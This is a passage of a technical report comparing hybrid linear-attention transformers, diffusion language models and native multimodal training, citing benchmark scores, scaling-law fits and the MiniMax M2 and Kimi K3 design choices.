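A model built as in the last column of the table would have trouble quoting its own input, despite its appeal. If keys have 128 components, at most 128 of them can be at right angles to each other. After 128 tokens, some keys must overlap, so a lookup returns a blend of several values.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved a more general limit in *Repeat After Me*. A two-layer transformer can copy strings exponentially long relative to its size, but no model with a fixed-size state can. A state of b bits has 2^b possible values, so once there are more possible texts than values, two different texts must leave the model in the same state, and it can't reproduce both. They also tested pretrained language models and found that transformers were much better than state-space models at copying and retrieving information from their context.

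In practice, though, models are probably limited by how they write entries, protect them from later ones and find them again, rather than by raw storage. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) investigates why retrieval breaks down in Mamba models, using phone books of 150 entries for an 8-billion-parameter model from Nvidia and 400 entries for a model from Mistral. A list of 150 ten-digit numbers contains about 5,000 bits, while a single 128 × 128 matrix of two-byte numbers holds 262,144, so there should be plenty of room even with the names included.

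If so, a better update rule could improve recall without a bigger state. Moonshot's experiments with tiny two-layer networks support this. A network using KDA learned to reverse random sequences and to look up values by key at lengths of up to 2,048 tokens. Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba that fades old contents but has no delta rule, failed both tasks in the same setup.

### Pure models and hybrids in matched tests

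Good comparisons train both designs on the same data with the same settings. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia did this with 8-billion-parameter Mamba, Mamba-2 and transformer models. After training on 1.1 trillion tokens, the two state-space models matched or beat the transformer on many of the six standard language tasks but fell short on others, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The team then trained Mamba-2 and the transformer on 3.5 trillion tokens, leaving out the original Mamba because it was too inefficient to train at that scale.

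A hybrid model keeps a few full-attention layers for exact lookups and uses layers that need less computation for the rest. The most informative test of this idea is *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which trained three models on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. Each had 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for any one token. One model used full attention in every layer. The other two used three linear layers for every full-attention layer. One of these used KDA in its linear layers, and the other used Gated DeltaNet, an older rule with a single forgetting rate for the whole matrix.

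| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | KDA hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| RULER (retrieval from 128,000 tokens) | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| Average of the long-context tests | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |
| LiveBench (after instruction training) | 45.7 | 46.4 | 45.2 |

The abstract's claim of a sizeable margin over full attention on all the tasks overstates a good result. In the detailed scores, the KDA hybrid loses to full attention on LiveBench and on two long-context tests, LongBench v2 and Frames, and ties on MATH. It still wins most comparisons, and it learned faster when the team trained both models on mathematics with reinforcement learning. The details of a hybrid matter a lot, because the Gated DeltaNet hybrid beat full attention on most short tests but fell behind on long contexts, where hybrids are supposed to be most useful.

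The proportion of attention layers matters too. *Kimi Linear* reports that, in smaller trials, a model with three KDA layers per attention layer had a validation perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 5.65, compared with 5.77 for an ordinary transformer using attention alone. With fifteen KDA layers per attention layer, perplexity rose to 5.82, worse than the ordinary transformer's.

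At a million tokens, the KDA hybrid generated each token about six times faster than full attention when it used the memory it saved to process more requests together, but only 2.2 times faster when it handled one request at a time. It read a prompt of a million tokens 2.9 times faster, while for prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens there was little difference.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

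In the same week, another Chinese company, MiniMax, made the opposite choice. Its M1 model had used a form of linear attention called Lightning Attention. The successor, M2, which has 230 billion parameters with 10 billion active, uses full attention in all 62 layers. Because so many people asked why, Haohai Sun, the head of M2's pretraining, published *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (MiniMax, 2025). Sun wrote that the company was still working on efficient attention, but that efficient attention "still has some way to go before it can definitively beat full ..." in a production system.

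According to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*, MiniMax tried hybrid models with Lightning Attention and others with sliding windows, in which a token can attend only to recent tokens. As the models grew, both kinds became worse at multi-hop reasoning (connecting separate clues across a long document).

MiniMax accepted high memory use to avoid this. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* lists eight key–value heads per layer and a context window of 196,608 tokens for M2. If each key and value contains 128 two-byte numbers, storing them for a full window takes about 50 gigabytes. K3, which has twelve times as many parameters, would need about 6 gigabytes at that length, though much of the difference comes from the compression in its remaining attention layers.

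In *Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025), tscholak, who works on hybrid models, argued that MiniMax had never claimed efficient attention had failed, although many readers took M2 as proof that it had. The company's later plans support him. In May 2026 a MiniMax research lead previewed a sparse attention mechanism that readers took to be meant for the next model, M3. *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) reports that, at a million tokens, the mechanism is claimed to read a prompt 9.7 times faster and generate text 15.6 times faster. Sparse attention compares each query with individual earlier tokens, though only some of them, so it can still look up an exact token, which a blended state cannot do reliably.

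The two findings can be reconciled because the companies tested different mechanisms, and M2 trained on 29.2 trillion tokens, about 20 times as many as the models in Moonshot's comparison. MiniMax's experience is good evidence that a hybrid can pass small-scale tests and still disappoint in a large model, but it is weaker evidence against hybrids that use the delta rule.

### Nemotron, Qwen and Kimi K3

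Nvidia has adopted hybrids for its Nemotron models. The 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-H has 24 Mamba-2 layers, 24 feed-forward layers that process each token separately, and only 4 attention layers. Other researchers now use it as a test bed. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026), for example, reproduces its architecture exactly to study training with four-bit numbers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in 2025, is also a hybrid. Closed laboratories publish little about their designs, but Epoch AI's timing measurements suggest that Anthropic has also reduced its use of full attention.

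Kimi K3 is the strongest evidence so far that hybrids work at large scale. Moonshot AI released it in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of a million tokens. According to codepointer, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis gave it 57.1 on its Intelligence Index at launch, compared with 59.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 51.1 for the next-highest-scoring open model. Moonshot AI acknowledges in *Kimi K3* (2026) that the model's user experience is noticeably behind that of the best closed models.

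K3's success doesn't show how much KDA contributed. Moonshot estimates that K3 turns compute into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2, but this includes the effects of changes to the data, the training recipe and the mixture-of-experts layers. K2 appeared in July 2025, so even the combined gain is slightly below the threefold yearly improvement that Genewein and colleagues assume. Nobody has published a full-attention model of the same size for comparison, and training one would be very expensive.

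Moving to a new architecture also takes a lot of engineering. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 990 trillion operations a second on large matrix multiplications but only about 67 trillion on its general-purpose units. A simple token-by-token recurrence can use only the slower units, so Moonshot's software processes tokens in blocks of 16, which turns a million sequential steps into 62,500 larger ones.

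Caching needed new software too. Servers normally save the keys and values from the opening of a prompt so that later requests with the same opening can reuse them. A recurrent state mixes all the tokens, so a server can resume only from points where it saved a copy of the state. Moonshot AI wrote caching code for this and contributed it to vLLM, a widely used serving program.

Switching to a new architecture may be getting easier. Moonshot reports that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's optimisation of such low-level code. If that becomes normal, the industry's investment in software for transformers will give them less of an advantage over competing architectures.

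### Lower costs on a similar curve

Hybrids clearly reduce the memory and computation needed for long contexts. This matters more now that reasoning models write long answers and agents keep records of their actions.

The effect on training is much smaller. Moonshot's researchers trained five sizes of model, with 653 million to 1.7 billion active parameters, and fitted these curves:

Full attention: L = 2.3092·C^(−0.0536)

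KDA hybrid: L = 2.2879·C^(−0.0527)

C is training compute in petaFLOP/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. In the range tested, the hybrid has a compute multiplier of about 1.16, equivalent to about five weeks of growth in compute at the current rate. The hybrid's curve is very slightly flatter than full attention's, so if we extend both curves, they cross at about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and full attention does better above that. This is well below the compute of today's largest training runs.

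That crossing point is an unreliable forecast. The exponents differ by only 0.0009, the formulas leave out the irreducible loss, and the team reused settings for the hybrid that it had tuned for full attention. As with model growth, better tuning could reveal a larger gain. But the fit shows no sign of the steeper curve that made the transformer so much better than the LSTM. On current evidence, hybrids have roughly the same exponent as transformers and a slightly lower constant.

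Longer contexts might still let systems do things they couldn't do before, such as working through a large codebase without losing track of details, though one result from K3 suggests caution. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, K3 scored 90.4 when it kept everything in its million-token window and 91.2 when the surrounding software condensed the record each time it reached 300,000 tokens. On that test, summarising worked as well as keeping the full record. A long software project may depend more on exact details, and the full-attention layers that hybrids keep would matter most there.

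## Generating text by diffusion

Hybrid models replace much of their attention but still generate text from left to right, one token at a time. A diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills them in over several passes, many at a time, much as image generators turn noise into a picture. The network is usually still a transformer, but it has a different training objective and generates text differently. Supporters expect diffusion models to generate text faster and also to learn more from a limited stock of text, which matters more for the course of AI progress than speed does.

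### Hiding tokens and restoring them

Masked diffusion, the most common version for text, trains a model on passages with gaps. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, used it to build a model called LLaDA. For each training text, their program draws a random share t between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability t. The transformer then predicts all the hidden tokens, using the visible ones on both sides. The two objectives compare as follows:

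Next-token prediction: L = −Σ log p(x_i | all earlier tokens), summed over every token

Masked diffusion: L = −average of (1/t)·Σ log p(x_i | visible tokens), summed over the hidden tokens

The average is over the random choices of t and of which tokens to hide. The factor 1/t compensates for the number of predictions changing with t. When t is 0.1, the model predicts only about a tenth of the tokens, so each prediction counts ten times.

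In training, an autoregressive model always predicts a given token from the same context, the words before it, while a diffusion model predicts it from text with different tokens hidden each time. A passage of 20 tokens gives an autoregressive model 20 prediction tasks, but a diffusion model can train on over a million versions of the passage, each with a different set of tokens hidden.

To generate text, the model begins with nothing but blanks after the user's prompt. In each pass it guesses every blank, keeps the guesses it is most confident about and blanks out the rest. A nine-word answer in three passes might develop like this:

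| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Start | □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ |
| After pass 1 | The □ left the □ □ □ □ □ |
| After pass 2 | The ferry left the harbour □ □ storm □ |
| After pass 3 | The ferry left the harbour before the storm arrived |

Generating text in fewer passes is faster but more prone to errors, because the model picks each word in a pass independently of the others. Suppose "San Francisco" and "New York" are equally likely answers. If the model samples both words in the same pass, half the time it will produce "San York" or "New Francisco".

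This basic version has two drawbacks. Filling one blank can change the vectors for every other token, so the model can't reuse stored keys and values as an autoregressive model does. The software also has to choose a maximum length before the model starts writing. Block diffusion avoids both problems by writing blocks of, say, 32 tokens from left to right and using diffusion only inside each block. With a block size of one, it becomes ordinary autoregressive generation.

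### From LLaDA to 100 billion parameters

Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters, from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. It scored 65.9 on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, compared with 65.4 for Meta's LLaMA3 8B, which had trained on 15 trillion tokens. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, it scored 49.8 to LLaMA3's 57.6. The two models learned from different data, so these scores are weak evidence about the diffusion objective. For a fairer test, the team trained autoregressive models on LLaDA's data, using up to 10^23 FLOP, and found broadly similar results on six tasks. They did not fit scaling curves, and some of the larger models they compared differed slightly in size.

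*Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) acknowledges that LLaDA still trailed Alibaba's Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 models. It presents iLLaDA, which has the same number of parameters as LLaDA but was trained on 12 trillion tokens. According to The Decoder's *ByteDance's "iLLaDA" is a diffusion language model that keeps up with Qwen2.5*, iLLaDA averages 63.9 on eight tests, just above the 63.3 of Qwen2.5 7B, a 2024 model. After instruction training, it scores 67.1 against Qwen's 77.1, a gap its developers attribute to the lack of reinforcement learning.

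The larger diffusion models began as autoregressive ones. In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) treated an existing autoregressive model as a diffusion model with a block size of one. They raised the block size in stages to 4,096 tokens, did most of the diffusion training at that size, and then shrank the blocks to make generation efficient. Their LLaDA2.0-flash has 100 billion parameters and appears to be the largest diffusion model with published details. Nvidia's Nemotron Diffusion family reaches 35 billion, according to *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026). Kimi K3, the hybrid autoregressive model, is 28 times the size of LLaDA2.0-flash.

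An autoregressive model can be converted into a diffusion model with relatively little training. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) describes how Google converted a Gemma 4 model with 25.2 billion parameters using less than 10 percent of the original's training tokens. Developers still have to pretrain the autoregressive model, so conversion can make generation faster but doesn't ease a shortage of text.

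### Speed for one user and for many

Most of the speed figures come from the models' makers. Inception Labs reports that Mercury, the first commercial diffusion language model, is up to ten times as fast as autoregressive models. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites that claim alongside reports that open models of comparable accuracy are about 2.5 times as fast. In 2025, Google DeepMind also presented its research model Gemini Diffusion as faster. More detailed figures exist for DiffusionGemma, which builds on Gemini Diffusion, but these also come from Google and Nvidia.

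In Google's launch benchmarks, DiffusionGemma produced 1,107 tokens a second, compared with 303 for a Gemma 4 model of the same size, but it scored lower on all six quality tests (The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise*). Thakoor later reported about 1,500 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip, averaging 20 tokens per pass.

The gain comes from using computing capacity that would otherwise sit idle. An autoregressive model serving one user reads its weights from memory for every token, and the chip spends most of its time waiting for them. Wang and colleagues calculate that an H100 needs to do about 300 operations per byte it reads to stay busy. The actual number is roughly the block size times the number of users served together, so for one user it is about 1 with an autoregressive model and about 256 with DiffusionGemma's 256-token blocks.

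A busy server running an autoregressive model can process 256 positions per pass by handling 256 users at once. Diffusion then has no idle capacity to use, and its repeated passes become a disadvantage. At 20 tokens per pass, DiffusionGemma needs about 13 passes to finish a block, and each pass processes all 256 positions, so by rough calculation it does 13 times as much arithmetic per token. Verdict's *Nvidia accelerates Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma* likewise reports Google's advice that autoregressive models may remain more efficient for high-volume cloud services.

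### Training on the same text hundreds of times

If new text runs short, developers will have to reuse old text. For autoregressive models, only about the first four passes over the same text help nearly as much as fresh text.

*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu et al., 2025) compared 100 diffusion models with 100 autoregressive ones. The models had between 7 million and 2.5 billion parameters and trained on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens for up to 800 passes. After a single compute-optimal pass over 100 million tokens, diffusion had a much higher loss than autoregression, 10.65 against 7.07. The best autoregressive model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes, and further training made it worse. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes and was still improving.

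To measure what repetition is worth, they fitted this formula:

D′ = U + U·R·(1 − e^(−(P−1)/R))

U is the number of unique tokens, P is the number of passes, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. The larger R is, the more slowly repetition loses its value. The fitted values of R were 494 for diffusion models and 31 for autoregressive models. A hundred passes over a text are therefore as useful to a diffusion model as fresh text 91 times as long, but to an autoregressive model they are only as useful as fresh text 31 times as long. The formula probably overstates how much autoregressive models gain from repetition, because it cannot represent a model that gets worse with more training.

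The compute at which diffusion draws level depends on the amount of text:

C_crit ≈ 192·U^2.174

| Unique tokens | Crossover compute |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.7 × 10^19 FLOP |
| 10 billion | 1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10 trillion | 3.5 × 10^30 FLOP |

For 100 million tokens, reaching the crossover takes about 16,000 times as much compute as the Chinchilla rule recommends for the same text. Ten times as much text raises the compute needed about 150-fold. The figure in the bottom row is thousands of times more compute than any developer has used in a training run, and at the current rate of growth, a 5,000-fold increase would take just over five years. That figure is also extrapolated from experiments with 100,000 times less text, so it shows only that frontier developers are probably a long way from the crossover for general text.

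Diffusion models may overtake autoregressive models with less compute than the formula predicts. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), Ni, Liu and colleagues trained one model of each kind, both with 1.7 billion parameters, for about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of mostly Python code. The diffusion model overtook the autoregressive one early in training on one pair of coding tests and near the end on another. The full run used about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly one-seventieth of the formula's threshold, although Ni and colleagues compared test scores and the formula predicts loss.

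Ni and colleagues also trained models with 1 billion parameters on a total of 96 billion tokens, varying how many were unique. A diffusion model with 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well as an autoregressive one with 1.5 billion, and they base their claim of a threefold gain in data efficiency on this result. With more than 1.5 billion unique tokens, the diffusion model did not overtake the autoregressive one before training ended. Overtaking happened sooner with larger models and later with better data. They estimate from preliminary experiments that a diffusion model needs over 100 times more training compute than an autoregressive one to reach its full potential.

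### A stronger autoregressive baseline

The main objection to these experiments is that the autoregressive models were poorly protected against memorisation. Both teams used a weight decay of 0.1, the usual setting for training on fresh text. Weight decay makes memorising harder by pulling the weights towards zero, and a model that sees the same text a hundred times may need much stronger decay. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), from Ni's group, found that removing weight decay badly damaged autoregressive models over 96 passes but hardly affected diffusion models.

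Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, tested other protections on models with 0.6 billion parameters, which made 120 passes over 3 billion tokens:

| Training method | Average accuracy on six tests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary autoregressive | 46.8 |
| Autoregressive with random masking of the input | 48.0 |
| Diffusion | 48.1 |
| Autoregressive with weight decay of 0.5 | 50.0 |
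| Autoregressive with dropout in the feed-forward layers | 51.3 |

Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. Prabhudesai and colleagues had tried it without success, but they applied it to attention, where Gao and colleagues also found little benefit.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) went back to 100 million unique tokens and trained both kinds of model with much stronger weight decay. At 257 million parameters, the autoregressive loss fell from 3.88 to 3.42 and the diffusion loss from 3.60 to 3.48, so diffusion no longer had the lower loss.

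Even that comparison is slightly unfair to diffusion, because its reported loss is an upper bound on the true value. When Wang and colleagues computed the exact value for a diffusion model, it was just under 2 percent lower than the bound. A correction of that size would bring 3.48 down to about 3.42, a tie.

These critiques seriously weaken the claim that diffusion learns more from scarce text. Much of the original advantage seems to come from random masking, which protects against memorising, and autoregressive models can get similar protection in other ways. But none of them repeated the 10-billion-token coding experiment with stronger weight decay, so diffusion may still have a real advantage at that scale.

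Autoregressive models can also use masking. Xu and colleagues added a second training loss in which the model predicts the next token from a partly masked text. When combined with strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique data. Training sets grow about 2.5-fold a year, so that gain equals three to four months of growth, while the threefold gain that Ni and colleagues claim would equal 14 months. Both conversions assume that the gains hold at much larger scales. The gains may matter sooner in fields where text is already scarce, such as clinical records or languages with few speakers.

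### Why autoregressive models remain the default

When fresh text is plentiful, diffusion models need more compute to train than autoregressive models. Earlier work found that they needed 16 times as much to reach the same loss. Wang and colleagues trained about 1,700 models to revisit that figure. They got 17.8 times with the old method and 12.8 times when they measured the exact loss. They reduced the gap further by training the models to work in blocks and by dividing the layers into a part that reads finished text and a part that fills in blanks. With both changes, the gap fell to 7.8 times for blocks of 32 tokens and 3.0 times for blocks of 4.

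At the current growth rate of compute, a 7.8-fold compute gap amounts to a delay of about 15 months, and a 3.0-fold gap to about 8 months. Smaller blocks save training compute by making the model more like an autoregressive one, but they limit its speed, since a model with blocks of 4 can't produce more than 4 tokens per pass. The gap hardly changed in a test with three times more compute than the largest runs used in the fit, so there's no sign that scale alone will close it soon.

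Prabhudesai and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. A diffusion model has to learn to predict tokens in many different orders, while an autoregressive model can specialise in one. The diffusion model also learns only from the tokens hidden in each example, about half of them on average. In *Continuous diffusion language models*, Dieleman (2026) adds that transformers can train on all the next-token predictions in a text in parallel, which made the autoregressive method extremely scalable.

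Existing software and training methods also favour autoregressive models. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) calls switching entirely to diffusion impractical today, because the infrastructure is immature and good output still takes many passes. According to Bie and colleagues, reinforcement learning is also harder with diffusion models, because standard methods need the probability of a whole answer, which is difficult to compute when the model could have filled in the blanks in many orders. This is a serious disadvantage now that so much progress comes from training models to reason.

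DiffusionGemma shows that developers can work around some of this. Google used reinforcement learning in its second training stage, and the model kept Gemma 4's ability to reason before answering. It can still write from left to right with only a small loss of quality, so one model could use diffusion to respond quickly to a single user and autoregressive generation on a server handling many requests.

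## Training on images, video and text together

Multimodal training uses several kinds of data (modalities), such as text, images, video and sound, to train one model. Unlike text diffusion, it changes the training data rather than the training objective. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers increasingly train frontier systems this way from the start but keep their recipes secret.

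Supporters expect training on images, video and text together to relieve the shortage of training text, improve reasoning in text, and make physical tasks such as steering a robot possible. These claims need separate tests, because a model can learn a lot about pictures without getting any better at text.

### Adding vision to a finished model, or starting with it

The simplest way to build a multimodal system is to extend a finished language model. A vision encoder, a separate network already trained on images, turns each image into a list of vectors. A small connecting layer converts these into the format the language model uses for its tokens, and further training teaches the model to use them. Native multimodal training instead starts with random weights and trains one model on every kind of data at once.

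Developers also have to choose where in the model to combine the modalities. In early fusion, pieces of the image enter the same transformer as the text at the first layer. In late fusion, a vision encoder processes the image first. A late-fusion model can still be native if its developers train the encoder and the transformer together from scratch.

*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) compares these designs using 457 trained models. The models had between 0.3 billion and 4 billion active parameters and learned from plain text, captioned images and web pages that mix the two. They took in images and text but produced only text. Loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.0492) with early fusion and C^(−0.0494) with late fusion, where C is training compute. Early fusion did slightly better in small models, trained faster and used less memory, so it saves some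 money, but it doesn't make loss fall faster as compute grows.

A native multimodal model is trained from scratch, so it has to learn language again. Shukor and colleagues compared native models with ones that began as a 1-billion-parameter language model, already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens of text. The native models caught up on captioned images within 100 billion multimodal tokens, but on text and mixed web pages they might need up to a trillion. Training from scratch is still worthwhile for a developer who would otherwise have to pay for the language model too, but a company that already owns a strong language model has less reason to do it.

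Adding modalities later also risks making a model worse at text. Khandelwal and colleagues took a model trained only on text and continued its training on 10 billion tokens of text and 40 billion of images and audio. Its text loss jumped and did not settle. When they used 40 billion tokens of text and 10 billion of images and audio, the loss stayed close to their prediction.

### From pixels to tokens or vectors

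A transformer takes a sequence of vectors as input, so the developer first has to cut each image into pieces. Shukor and colleagues shrank each image to 224 × 224 pixels and divided it into 14 × 14 pixel squares, which gives 16 rows of 16, or 256 patches. Each patch contains 588 numbers (14 × 14 pixels in three colours), and a single linear layer turns them into a vector. These vectors are continuous, meaning their components can take any value.

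The alternative is to turn each image into a sequence of discrete tokens, like those used for text. A tokenizer network compresses each patch of the image and replaces it with the nearest entry in a fixed list. *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used 1,024 tokens per image, drawn from a list of 8,192. Each token then carries 13 bits, so the whole image takes up about 1.7 kilobytes. A raw image of 256 × 256 pixels takes up 197 kilobytes, so the compression inevitably loses some detail.

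With discrete tokens, one loss covers everything, since the model predicts the next image token exactly as it predicts the next word. With continuous vectors, there is no list of possible answers to assign probabilities to. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, therefore use next-token prediction for text and a form of diffusion, called flow matching, for images and video frames:

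z_t = (1 − t)·ε + t·z_0

L_flow = average of ‖v(z_t, t, context) − (z_0 − ε)‖²

L = L_text + 3·L_flow

Here z_0 is the clean image in vector form, ε is random noise, and t is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets the mixture of the two. The network outputs v, its estimate of the direction from the noise to the clean image. The factor of 3 balances the two parts of the loss. To generate a picture, the model starts from noise and takes 25 small steps in the directions it predicts.

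This scheme needs few changes to handle video. Tong and colleagues sample one frame per second and encode each frame as a separate image. The vectors within a frame can all attend to one another and to everything earlier, but not to later frames.

Their model is not fully native by Shukor's definition because it relies on a frozen vision encoder, SigLIP 2, which other researchers had trained on images with text descriptions. The encoder therefore already encoded some information about how words relate to pictures before joint training began.

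### Competition and synergy between modalities

Two modalities in one model might share useful patterns, or they might compete for its parameters. Aghajanyan and colleagues were among the first to measure this, in over 250 training runs with seven kinds of data, including text, speech, images, code and molecules. They fitted this formula to pairs of them:

L(N, D_i, D_j) = ½·[L(N, D_i) + L(N, D_j)] − C_ij + A_ij/N^a + B_ij/(D_i + D_j)^b

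N is the number of parameters, and D_i and D_j are the numbers of tokens of each kind. The bracket gives the average loss of two separate models. C_ij is the most that shared patterns could reduce the loss, and the last two terms are the loss added by competition, which shrinks as the model and its training set grow. Joint training gives a lower loss than separate training once C_ij is larger than the sum of those two terms.

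For speech and text, the formula put the break-even point requiring the least compute at 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, and it did better than the average of two separate models. This tested the formula's prediction on a larger model, but for only one pair of data types. The average also doesn't show whether text improved, or got worse while speech improved enough to make up for it.

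Khandelwal and colleagues measured each direction separately in 268 runs, using mixture-of-experts models with up to 8.3 billion parameters and 150 billion training tokens. For a mixture of text and images, their fit says that the model learns text as if it had less data and fewer parameters:

Effective text = D·e^(−0.558·h)

Effective parameters = N·e^(−0.46·h)

The letter h stands for the share of training tokens that come from image data. The formulas give these values:

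| Share of image data | Text data that still counts | Parameters that still count |
|---|---|---|
| 9 percent | 95 percent | 96 percent |
| 25 percent | 87 percent | 89 percent |
| 50 percent | 76 percent | 79 percent |

The top row matches an example in the study, where 100 billion image tokens cancel the benefit of about 51 billion out of a trillion text tokens. At the rate training sets are growing, losing 5 percent of the text sets a developer back by roughly three weeks. With an equal mixture, the loss of data alone sets the developer back by nearly four months.

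Tong and colleagues found that mixing text with an equal amount of other data did almost no damage to a model's text predictions. They trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and others on the same text plus 520 billion tokens of other data. The model trained with uncaptioned video predicted ordinary web text as well as the text-only model, or slightly better. Adding captioned images made these predictions worse. Every mixture did somewhat worse than text alone on a different collection of writing, so the models lost a little generality.

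The two studies' results probably differ because they used different data and model designs. Khandelwal's images came with captions, and Tong and colleagues trace much of the harm to captions, whose language is unlike ordinary prose. The models also shared parameters differently. Tong's main model had separate feed-forward layers for text and images, which reduced text perplexity from 15.93 to 15.13 in a direct comparison. When the team switched to mixture-of-experts layers with 256 small experts, most experts specialised in text. Khandelwal's models chose among 16 larger experts, which did not specialise by modality. Interference therefore seems to depend heavily on the design, but nobody has yet run both designs on the same data.

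### Does vision need more data than language?

Tong and colleagues also trained models of many sizes at several compute budgets to find the best balance between parameters and data. In an ordinary dense model, the best number of text tokens grew with compute (C) as C^0.53, close to the Chinchilla result. The best number of image tokens grew faster, as C^0.63, so a single model cannot have the best balance for both. If the right amounts of image and text data are in balance at a billion parameters, a model with a trillion parameters needs 51 times as much image data relative to text.

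Mixture-of-experts layers narrow this gap, with exponents of 0.64 for images and 0.59 for text. By the same calculation, the relative need for image data with these layers rises about tenfold as active parameters increase from a billion to a trillion.

Vision doesn't always require this much data. Khandelwal and colleagues represented images as discrete tokens and found that parameters and image data should grow at the same rate, each as C^0.50. The largest models in both studies are far smaller than frontier systems, so a developer would have to repeat the measurement with its own encoder and loss before relying on a ratio for a trillion-parameter model.

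### How much video is there, in tokens?

Tong and colleagues present the visual world as a way past the limited supply of text. The amount available looks enormous, but the number of tokens depends mostly on how a developer chooses to encode it. Suppose, for illustration, that a company can lawfully use a billion hours of video:

| What the model receives | Tokens per second | Tokens in a billion hours |
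|---|---|---|
| A transcript of continuous speech | 3 | 12 trillion |
| One frame every ten seconds, 256 tokens each | 26 | 92 trillion |
| One frame per second, 256 tokens each | 256 | 922 trillion |
| 24 frames per second, 1,024 tokens each | 24,576 | 88,500 trillion |

The transcript estimate is based on 150 spoken words a minute and four tokens for every three words. The third row combines Tong's sampling rate with Shukor's patches. The last row uses Aghajanyan's tokenizer on every frame, at 24 frames per second. The visual estimates for the same videos differ by a factor of 960.

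Most of those tokens also repeat one another. In a recorded lecture, the wall behind the speaker looks the same in every frame. If 90 percent of the tokens at one frame per second can be predicted from the previous frame, only 92 trillion of the 922 trillion contain something new. If the share is 99 percent, that number falls to 9 trillion, less than a third of the training set for MiniMax's M2.

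Developers would run out of compute before they ran out of video. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 922 trillion tokens, in a single pass, takes about 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is comparable to today's largest training runs. Using every frame at the higher resolution would take 96 times as much compute, or nearly three more years of compute growth.

### Video as a substitute for text

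The number of tokens matters less than how much the model learns about language from each one. In Tong's experiment, which gives the best available estimate, adding 520 billion tokens of video to 520 billion tokens of text hardly changed the model's error on text. Doubling the text instead would have removed about 21 percent of the error that comes from having too little data, based on the exponent of 0.34 that Khandelwal and colleagues fitted for text. On this evidence, a token of video is worth almost nothing as a replacement for a token of text, so even a very large supply of video doesn't help much.

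Speech is the exception, because it can be transcribed. By the estimate above, a billion hours of video would yield at most 12 trillion tokens of text. That would extend a training set the size of M2's by 41 percent, equal to about four and a half months of growth at the current rate. The real gain would be smaller, since many videos contain little speech, and a lot of what people say in them is repetitive or already written down.

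Video also has alternatives, such as the data from simulations and real-world interaction that Genewein and colleagues suggest. Developers can tailor this data to the skills they want models to learn, which is harder with ordinary footage.

The supply of images and video is much more useful for learning about the visual world, and developers will need fresh material. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a second pass over the same images was 63 percent as useful as new ones, a third pass 23 percent and a fifth only 3 percent. Repeated images lose their value faster than repeated text. The difference may come partly from the mixture-of-experts design of the models they trained, since repeated text also loses its value sooner in such models than in dense ones.

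### Does training on images improve reasoning in text?

There is little direct evidence on this question. *Acquiring Linguistic Knowledge from Multimodal Input* (2024) pointed out that few researchers who train multimodal models test them on language-only tasks. Newer scaling studies do test models on text, but they mainly measure how well the models predict it, and a small change in prediction error doesn't show whether a model reasons better.

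Those measurements show no sign of a large benefit. At 10^21 FLOP, Tong's dense multimodal model had a slightly better perplexity on web text than a text-only model, at 13.3 compared with 13.6. With mixture-of-experts layers, the multimodal model did slightly worse, at 12.3 compared with 12.0. Each difference was a little over 0.02 in the loss. The text loss of Shukor's native models fell in proportion to C^(−0.042), where C is training compute. This was no faster than the C^(−0.048) reported for GPT-3, although the data were different.

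Language helps vision much more clearly than vision helps language. When Tong and colleagues added text to a fixed amount of image data, the quality of generated images rose at every budget they tried. They also trained a model on 20 billion tokens of questions about pictures and 80 billion tokens of ordinary text. It answered such questions better than a model trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone. Khandelwal and colleagues also found that text helped with understanding images, but it interfered with generating them.

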